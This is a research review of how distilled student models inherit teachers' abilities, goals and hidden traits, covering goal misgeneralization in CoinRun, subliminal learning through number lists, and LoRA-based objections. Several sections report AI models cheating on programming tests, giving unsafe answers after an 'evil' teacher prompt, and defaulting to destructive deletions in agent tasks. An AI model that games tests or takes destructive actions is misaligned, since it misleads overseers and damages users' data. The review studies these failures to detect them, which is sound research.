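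The next experiments used more data from the same mathematics problems. Fine-tuning on about 39,000 correct solutions, as many as reinforcement learning had produced, did almost as well as reinforcement learning on the other tasks. Fine-tuning did as well or better when the data also included about 98,000 incorrect attempts, which matched the total number of attempts from reinforcement learning. With this larger amount of data, a mixture of 90% from the reinforcement-trained model and 10% from Qwen3-14B gave the best results and beat reinforcement learning. A separate check suggested that the extra computation alone didn't explain the improvement.

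Hou and colleagues suggest that incorrect attempts may help because they contain useful steps. They also found that larger training sets covered more of the rare methods for solving problems. Another language model labelled the methods in each solution and identified 138 in all. Students trained on larger sets used the rare methods more often on MMLU-Pro and solved more questions with them.

The reasoning results match the game results most closely on robustness. Weltevrede's student agents did better in new mazes after seeing more varied play from the same training mazes, and Hou's student language models did better on new tasks after seeing more solutions to the same training problems. In both cases, robustness depended on how thoroughly the data covered each task, as well as on the number of tasks.

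Hou and colleagues also give a proof, but it supports the result less directly. In a simplified one-layer model with K methods for each question, reinforcement learning trains the model to use all the methods equally. Fine-tuning generalizes to a method if its share of the data is at least 1/log K and fails if the share is at most 1/K. Since the shares add up to one, at most log K methods can meet the first condition. Drawing more solutions from the same source adds examples of a rare method but doesn't raise its expected share, so the proof doesn't explain why a larger set should help.

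The experiments also don't show that fine-tuning can replace reinforcement learning, because the best data came mostly from a model already trained with reinforcement learning. That is the relevant case for distillation. A student can apparently keep its teacher's gains on new tasks if it sees enough of the teacher's attempts, at least when the teacher was trained from the student's own base model. The same amount of data from the unrelated Qwen3-14B worked less well, which agrees with Li's finding that students learn more from teachers that reason in a compatible way.

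### A teacher and its students on unfamiliar programs

*Executable Counterfactuals* (Vashishtha, Dai et al., 2025) reports scores for both the teacher and its students. In each problem, the model must work out what a program would have returned if one input had been different and a hidden value had stayed the same.

Take a program that multiplies x by a hidden whole number r from 1 to 8, divides by 6 and returns the remainder. With x = 2 it returned 4, so r must be 2, 5 or 8. If x had been 3, it would have returned 0 or 3, and a complete answer lists both. The metric was an F1 score, which gives partial credit, so answering only 0 would earn 67%.

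All the training problems used programs with simple if-else conditions. One set of students learned from the reasoning traces of DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter distilled model, and another learned by reinforcement learning, with 24 attempts per problem. The tests added longer programs, programs with several hidden values, and programs with while loops, which repeat a step until a condition changes. The table gives F1 scores for students with 7 billion parameters.

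| | If-else, as in training | Longer if-else | Several hidden values | While loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 38.8 | 54.9 | 21.6 | 7.3 |
| Trained on traces | 75.8 | 61.4 | 24.9 | 2.5 |
| Reinforcement learning | 81.7 | 75.0 | 40.3 | 11.2 |
| Teacher of the trace students | 86.0 | 89.7 | 57.1 | 69.7 |

The student trained on traces came within about 10 points of its teacher on familiar programs. The gap grew to 28 points on longer programs, 32 on those with several hidden values and 67 on those with while loops. Testing only on familiar programs would have made the student look like a good copy, much as the robot-arm students looked equally good at their training positions.

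The paper's abstract is too broad in its claim that training on traces reduces accuracy on unfamiliar tasks. The 7-billion-parameter student improved slightly on two of the three new types of program and got worse only on while loops. It did not improve on math word problems, though the students trained by reinforcement learning did.

The students' traces suggest what went wrong. On harder programs, those trained on traces often stopped working out the hidden value and instead listed every possibility, assumed a convenient number or split the problem into needless cases. A language model that graded the reasoning scored their planning much lower on unfamiliar programs than on familiar ones. Students trained by reinforcement learning kept to the right plan but made more mistakes carrying it out, which helps explain why they too scored only 11.2% on while loops.

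The teacher scored 69.7% on while loops, which complicates the case against trace distillation because the teacher is itself a student that DeepSeek distilled from R1. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an ordinary model of the same size and family, scored 11.2%. The comparison isn't exact, since DeepSeek started from the base version of Qwen2.5-32B. R1's samples also included a large share of code, so while loops were probably familiar to the teacher. Still, models fine-tuned on traces handled these programs well when the traces covered a wide range of problems and badly when every trace was about the same kind of program.

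## What carries over about goals

In goal misgeneralization, a system keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue something its training didn't reward. This differs from the failure of a student that can't trace a while loop, which lacks a skill. Game agents provide the clearest examples of goal misgeneralization. Whether a student would pick up such a goal depends on what its teacher's recordings show and, for language models, also on signals in the text that a reader can't see.

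### The coin at the end of the level

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained PPO agents on CoinRun, one of the Procgen games. The player starts on the left of a level and has to get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. Touching the coin ends the level and earns 10 points, the only points in the game. During training the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent still ran and jumped competently, but it generally ignored the coin and went to the end of the level.

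The CoinRun agent's reward was correct throughout, but the agent scores badly once the coin moves. The Krull agents described earlier, in contrast, scored well by a route the designers hadn't intended.

An agent that ignores the coin will still run into it fairly often, so its score should be compared with a baseline. *CoinRun* (2023) repeated the experiment with 100,000 training levels and 200 million steps. Its agent got the moved coin in 59.1% of levels, only slightly more than the 55.5% for a baseline agent.

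Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem, and more random placement helped further. The amount needed varies between games. In a maze game where the reward was a piece of cheese, Langosco's team placed the cheese at random within a region around the upper right corner, and the agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

The team also tested whether the CoinRun agent's goal was to go right or to reach the wall. They made the wall permeable, and the agent passed through and kept going right all 114 times it reached the wall. The agent's critic, the part that estimates future reward, gave its highest values just before the wall, and the presence of a coin did not discernibly change those values. Two parts of the same agent had therefore learned different substitutes for the coin. A student trained on the agent's actions would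 learn to go right, while one trained on the critic's values would learn to value reaching the wall.

### What a student could learn from this agent

Suppose a fresh student copies the CoinRun agent's moves. Two simple rules could explain what it sees.

| Situation | "Reach the coin" | "Go right" | Teacher's move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin at the right-hand end | Right | Right | Right |
| Coin behind the player | Left | Right | Right |

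The teacher's ordinary play contains only the situation in the top row. Both rules match the teacher equally well there, so any distillation loss is the same for both. Random moves like those in Rusu's recordings would put the player in more places, but they wouldn't move the coin.

Which rule the student learns then depends on its own biases. Langosco and colleagues suggest that agents learn a substitute goal when that goal relies on simpler features than the intended one or provides more frequent feedback. Frequency should matter less to a distilled student, because the teacher labels every frame, but simplicity should matter just as much. In another of their mazes, an agent that had learned to reach a yellow diagonal line was given a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, and it chose the gem 89% of the time. A student with the same kind of network may well share such preferences,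 and so repeat its teacher's mistake without having seen an example of it.

Adding levels with moved coins would make matters worse. In reinforcement learning these levels help, because an agent that runs past the coin misses its reward. In distillation the label is the teacher's move, so each such level trains the student to run past the coin. Suppose the coin is behind the student, and a coin-seeking student gives "right" a probability of 0.05 while a student that always heads right gives it 0.95. Their losses on the teacher's move are 3.00 and 0.05. If one frame in a hundred is like this, the average losses differ by only 0.03, but nothing in the other 99 frames favors the coin-seeking student.

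Varied recordings, which made Weltevrede's students more robust, would therefore also make a student copy a wrong goal more exactly. Letting the student choose its own moves during training would have the same effect. Czarnecki and colleagues found that this brought students much closer to their teacher in situations outside their usual paths, which is a drawback when the teacher is wrong in those situations.

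Copying more of the teacher's internals probably wouldn't help either. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) studied whether a CoinRun agent could ask a supervisor for help in unfamiliar situations. When the agent used its internal state to decide when to ask, it asked only after making mistakes, and further tests suggested that this state didn't represent the coin at all. If so, a student can't recover the intended goal from the teacher's activations.

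This conclusion rests on reasoning, because no published experiment seems to have distilled an agent with a known wrong goal and then moved the reward to see what the student does. Lyle and colleagues come closest. They distilled PPO agents into fresh networks and tested them on new levels, but they didn't move the reward from its usual location.

A direct test would train several students on the CoinRun agent's ordinary play and several others on its play with moved coins, then compare how often each group gets a moved coin. It would also have to rule out incompetence as the reason a student misses the coin. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) does this by checking that a policy still performs well on levels where the two goals coincide, and that it still earns a high score for the substitute goal on levels where they differ.

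### What a language student adds

Pretraining biases a student toward one interpretation of its data over another. The pretraining text contains a great deal about what people want from games, software and assistants, which may lead the student to learn the intended goal where a randomly initialized network would learn the simplest rule.

The prior can also favour the wrong reading. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) gave the 280-billion-parameter language model Gopher ten example dialogues about evaluating expressions such as j + o − 6. In every example, the computer asked for the values of two unknown letters and then gave the answer. "Ask for whatever is missing" and "ask something before answering" both fit these examples. When given 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, the model responded "What's 6?", although its instructions were to give the value once all the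 variables were known. The experiment used prompting, which changes no weights, rather than distillation, but it involves the same choice between rules that fit the examples equally well.

Shah and colleagues count this as goal misgeneralization because their definition covers any learning system. The model must be able to do the intended task in the new setting, and its behaviour there must fit some other goal. The model doesn't need to represent that goal internally or desire it.

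Reasoning traces add information that game recordings lack. A CoinRun teacher that writes before it moves might write "The coin is at the far end, so I'll go right" or "I need to get to the far end", and on ordinary levels it would make the same moves either way. A student trained on the text has to predict the word "coin" only in the first case, so the text can favour one goal even though the moves fit both. This helps only if the traces are faithful. A teacher that writes about coins but simply runs right could produce a student that does the same.

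Traces may also convey a motive the developer doesn't want to pass on. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Azarbal and colleagues (2025) had a model solve programming problems under a prompt that encouraged it to cheat on the tests. They removed the solutions that cheated, then trained the model on the honest ones without the prompt. Afterwards the model tended to cheat more, and this could happen even when it was evaluated on problems from the same distribution as the training problems.

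The code was honest, but the reasoning before it often discussed the tests. In half the traces the model mentioned a test case, in 32% it said it intended to pass the tests, and in 20% it pointed out that one of the tests was wrong. When one of the researchers sampled ten traces, seven looked innocent, two were as suspicious as the examples in the post, and one was borderline. This visible interest in tests may explain the result. Hidden signals could also explain it, because they pass most easily when the teacher and student are the same model, as they were here, with and without a prompt. Training only on traces that never mention tests would help separate the two explanations.

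Azarbal's later method, recontextualization, reverses the procedure. The model writes responses under a prompt that discourages misbehaviour, and training then reinforces those responses under a more permissive prompt, so that the model behaves well even when the prompt allows misbehaviour.

Ordinary distillation data may not have perfect labels. *Countdown-Code* (2026) reports that about 1.2% of the traces in a filtered dataset from OpenAI's o4-mini contained reward hacks. A student trained on such data can learn to cheat from examples of cheating, not only from the reasoning around honest answers.

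### Traits in unrelated data

Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) showed in *Subliminal Learning* that one model can pass a trait to another through data that contains no mention of it. They told a teacher model that it loved cats and had it continue lists of random numbers. They discarded every response that contained anything but numbers, then used the rest to fine-tune a student, which was a copy of the original model without the instruction about cats. The student became more likely to name cats as its favourite animal. This happened mainly when the teacher and student shared a base model.

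A short derivation shows why sharing a base model matters. It treats the trait as a small change in the teacher's weights. Let θ₀ be the starting weights of both models, Δ the teacher's change, and J the Jacobian, a matrix that gives the effect of a small change in each weight on the outputs the student will see. To first order, the teacher's outputs have moved by JΔ. If the student takes one gradient step of size η to reduce half the squared gap between its outputs and the teacher's, its weights change by

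$$\delta = \eta\, J^\top J \Delta$$

The overlap between this change and the teacher's is

$$\delta \cdot \Delta = \eta\,\lVert J\Delta \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

The student therefore never moves away from the teacher's change, and moves partly along it whenever that change affects the visible outputs at all. If the teacher's change came from a small step on some loss $L_T$, such as one that rewards liking cats, then $\Delta = -\epsilon \nabla L_T$, and the student's step alters that same loss by

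$$\nabla L_T \cdot \delta = -\frac{\eta}{\epsilon}\,\lVert J\Delta \rVert^2 \le 0$$

The student improves as measured by the teacher's loss, even though its training data contains only numbers. Training with KL divergence puts another matrix between $J^\top$ and $J$, but this matrix has no negative eigenvalues, so the signs stay the same.

In a toy model with two weights, u and v, the preference for cats is v and one of the number outputs is u + v. Training the teacher to prefer cats raises both v and the number output by 0.2. A student that starts with the teacher's original weights is then trained only on the number output. Both weights affect that output equally, so a step of size 0.5 raises each by 0.1. The student's output now matches the teacher's, and its preference for cats has risen by half as much as the teacher's did.

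### Students that start elsewhere

The derivation needs the same Jacobian for both models, as *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) also points out. A student with different starting weights has its own Jacobian J′, and its outputs g fall short of the teacher's for many reasons besides the trait. Writing e for that shortfall, the overlap becomes

$$\delta' \cdot \Delta = \eta\; e \cdot (J'\Delta)$$

which can be positive, zero or negative. In the toy example, suppose that another student's number output is u − v and is also 0.2 too low. The same step raises u by 0.1 and lowers v by 0.1. Its number output matches the teacher's, but it likes cats less than before.

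Rusu's Atari students started from new random weights, so they have no such guarantee. They can still learn a goal from moves that depend on it. Even a game student that shared its teacher's starting weights might receive a weaker signal. According to *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, the alignment weakens when the student sees far fewer outputs than the network has internal features, and an Atari network has at most 18 outputs.

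The guarantee doesn't cover the models DeepSeek distilled from R1 either, because they started from Qwen and Llama models while R1 started from DeepSeek-V3-Base. It is more relevant to the newer practice of merging specialist teachers into one student, because the teachers often start from the same base model as the student.

Real training also departs from the derivation even when the weights match. According to *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026), the theorem concerns the first step and doesn't ensure that later steps stay aligned once the teacher has moved far from the start. A larger change in the teacher initially gives a clearer signal but also makes the approximation worse. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) uses an error term for the effects that a first-order account omits. These include weight decay, changes in the Jacobian during training, and the way the common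 optimizer AdamW rescales each weight's step.

### The objection from low-rank fine-tuning

Two papers from June 2026 argue that subliminal learning depends on a particular way of training. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a cheap form of fine-tuning that freezes the original weight matrix $W_0$ and learns a correction from two thin matrices:

$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

The rank r limits how complex the correction can be, and α scales the correction. For a matrix with 3,584 rows and columns, a rank of 8 means training about 57,000 numbers instead of 12.8 million.

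Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, trained students on 10,000 number sequences at many LoRA ranks. The effect was weak at very low and very high ranks and peaked in between, at rank 8 for cats and rank 64 for eagles. It disappeared when they trained all the weights. The prompt mattered as much as the rank. The table shows how often Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct mentioned wolves after learning from a teacher with a preference for wolves, compared with 8.9% before training. The prompts introduce the model either as Qwen, its default, or as ChatGPT.

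| Prompt in training | Prompt in testing | Rank 2 | Rank 8 | Rank 32 | Rank 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Qwen | 1.0% | 20.8% | 50.4% | 22.0% |
| Qwen | None | 11.4% | 12.9% | 12.9% | 10.7% |
| ChatGPT | ChatGPT | 61.0% | 97.9% | 95.7% | 17.9% |
| ChatGPT | Qwen | 1.0% | 0.9% | 0.7% | 0.6% |

A student model named wolves in nearly every answer under one prompt but almost never under another. Nief and colleagues traced much of the effect to tokens that appeared in both training and testing. Applying the learned correction only at the word "Qwen" in the prompt restored most of the effect for cats and eagles, while applying it everywhere except that word removed the effect. A preference that depends on a word in the prompt isn't much like a stable goal.

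*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) also found no effect from full fine-tuning in three models, Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B. Training with the adaptive optimizer Adam reliably passed on the trait, but plain gradient descent did not, even though it reached a similarly low loss.

These results are consistent with the derivation, even though the effect failed to appear under the conditions the derivation assumes, which are plain gradient steps on all the weights. The derivation gives the direction of the student's first step but not its size, and the gradients in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* carried only a weak signal along the teacher's direction.

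The objection doesn't refute the original finding, because Nief and colleagues could study only open models. Cloud and colleagues saw their strongest effects in models they fine-tuned through OpenAI's service, and OpenAI hasn't disclosed how that service trains them.

Other work suggests that small experiments may underestimate the effect. In *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared each student with a matched one whose teacher had no special trait. The teacher's favourite animal gained more than every alternative for 2 of 16 animals with 1,000 examples, and for 14 with 40,000. They also gave a teacher an "evil" system prompt and trained students on its harmless-looking output. Judge models rated 10.7% of the students' answers unsafe after 10,000 examples and 33.7% after 40,000, compared with 2.0%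 for the control.

Dong and colleagues also found transfer between model families, though it was noisier and showed clearly only after they subtracted the control's score. A shared starting point therefore explains one way hidden traits can transfer, but it isn't strictly necessary. These students were also trained with LoRA, so the experiments don't address the objection about full fine-tuning.

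A student may acquire only a rough version of its teacher's preference. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (Zhao and Zhong, 2026) measured how much each of 30 possible answers gained in the student when the teacher preferred one of them. In 75% of the 900 cases, some other answer gained more than the one the teacher preferred. For instance, a teacher that preferred emerald could increase the student's preference for green more than for emerald. A developer who tests a student only for the teacher's exact trait could therefore miss a related one.

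### Destructive actions in distilled agents

In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) tested a trait that matters more than a harmless liking for wolves, a tendency to delete things. They created a teacher by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 150 tasks where deletion was the right response, such as removing a spam account. The teacher then wrote 400 short plans for safe tasks such as reading files and producing reports. The researchers discarded every plan that named a destructive tool or contained a word like "remove", "wipe" or "clean", and trained a student on the rest.

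The test used 100 ambiguous tasks, such as handling a suspicious file, where the agent could delete something or take a milder action like archiving it. The table shows the percentage of trials in which the agent's first substantive action was destructive.

| Teacher | Student | Student before | Student after (average) | Three training runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | Llama 8B | 1.2 | 35.5 | 59.8, 8.8, 37.8 |
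| Llama 8B | Llama 3B | 3.6 | 16.6 | 28.0, 21.8, 0.0 |
| Llama 8B | Qwen 7B | 16.2 | 25.5 | 35.4, 3.6, 37.4 |
| Llama 3B | Llama 3B | 3.6 | 10.7 | 16.0, 2.2, 14.0 |
| Llama 3B | Llama 8B | 1.2 | 16.0 | 22.6, 5.2, 20.2 |

Only part of the student's rise from 1.2% to 35.5% came from the teacher's bias. A student whose teacher had trained on random harmless tasks also reached 16.4%. Dang and colleagues therefore built a format-matched control. Its teacher learned the same 150 tasks in the same format, but with every destructive tool replaced by a reversible one, and its student reached 6.9%. The untrained model writes plans of about 65 words with several tool calls, while all the fine-tuned teachers write short plans with about one tool call. A student that has learned to commit to a single action immediately will sometimes choose a destructive one.

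To reduce this effect, the researchers let the agents investigate before acting. A simulated environment carried out the agents' tool calls over up to eight turns. Here are the results for the 8-billion-parameter models.

| Model | First action destructive | Episodes that ended in destruction |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.2% | 6.4% |
| Student of the random-task teacher | 5.1% | 5.4% |
| Format-matched student | 4.9% | 11.2% |
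| Student of the deletion teacher | 24.9% | 33.9% |

The controls now stay close to the untrained model in their first actions, while the deletion teacher's student is 20 points above the format-matched student. This is the best evidence in the study that a specific trait passed through the filtered plans.

The evidence for transfer between model families is weaker. The Qwen student gained 9.3 points on average, but one of its three runs ended well below where it started. The controls used only Llama students, for whom random tasks alone added 15 points, so the Qwen gain could come entirely from the change in style. Training runs vary so much that three are too few to measure the size of any of these effects. In one case, deleting a single plan from the training data raised a student's rate from 8.8% to 27.8%.

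Dang and colleagues couldn't find what carries the trait. On shared prompts, the tools in the deletion teacher's remaining plans were milder than those in the format-matched control's, so a student that copied the visible choices should have become more cautious. The filter may carry information, because it removed between 39% and 84% of the plans, depending on the run, and the prompts that survived might indicate what the teacher tended to do on the others. But students with 14 and 32 billion parameters also acquired the trait, and the filter kept most of their data. A language model that audited the filtered plans flagged only one of 1,200, and removing that plan didn't reduce transfer.

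Dang trained all the student models with LoRA, at rank 16 in the main experiments, so the objection about low-rank training also applies to them.

### Habits and goals

An agent with a goal changes its actions when circumstances change so that they still serve the same end, whereas a habit repeats the same action or way of working. Langosco and colleagues measure this difference by comparing how probable an agent's path would be if it were pursuing some goal and if it were following an arbitrary rule. In a small grid world, a policy that walked to the goal's former position had a 99.99% probability of being goal-directed. A policy that had memorized one route, and got stuck when it started elsewhere, had a 6.7% probability. The calculation is impractical in larger environments, so researchers there have to change the circumstances and watch what the system does.

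Studies of distilled agents have mostly measured habits. *Agent trajectories as programs* (Oderinwale, 2026) compared the sequences of actions that coding agents take on SWE-bench, a set of software repair tasks. One agent, SWE-agent-LM-32B, is a Qwen model trained on the recorded work of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Its actions differed from its teacher's by a Jensen–Shannon divergence (a symmetric relative of KL divergence) of 0.25, while models of different generations within one family differed by 0.52. The teacher and student also shared their most distinctive habit, running a test straight after creating a file.

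This comparison covers only one pair and doesn't include the Qwen model before distillation, so it can't show how much of the similarity came from the teacher's data. Two agents can also create files and run tests in the same order while pursuing quite different goals.

Dang's deletion student looks more like an agent with a bad default than one that seeks destruction. When the instructions forbade destructive actions, nearly all the students obeyed, choosing them 0 to 3% of the time in almost every condition and 14.1% in one. The student chose destruction 82.7% of the time when the menu had only one harmless option, compared with 35.5% on the full menu. A teacher that had learned to destroy things only after a trigger phrase did not pass this rule on to its students, though it had also learned the behaviour less strongly.

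| Experiment | What differed in the test | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Langosco and colleagues, CoinRun | The coin moved, and the wall let the agent through | Pursuit of a goal, in an agent that nobody had distilled |
| Azarbal and colleagues, programming | New problems of the same kind | A tendency to cheat |
| Nief and colleagues, favourite animals | Questions instead of number lists, and sometimes a new prompt | A stated preference |
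| Dang and colleagues, single plans | Ambiguous tasks instead of safe ones | The first choice of action |
| Dang and colleagues, several turns | A chance to investigate, with real consequences in the simulation | Whether that choice persists |
| Oderinwale, coding agents | Nothing deliberate | Habits of working |

An experiment on goals would have to remove the student's usual means of reaching them. A researcher could take away the deletion tools from Dang's student but leave it able to overwrite a file or move it to a folder that empties overnight. A student that only has a habit of using those tools should archive the file, while one that pursues destruction should find another way to get rid of it. The same test on the teacher would show whether it had such a goal to pass on.
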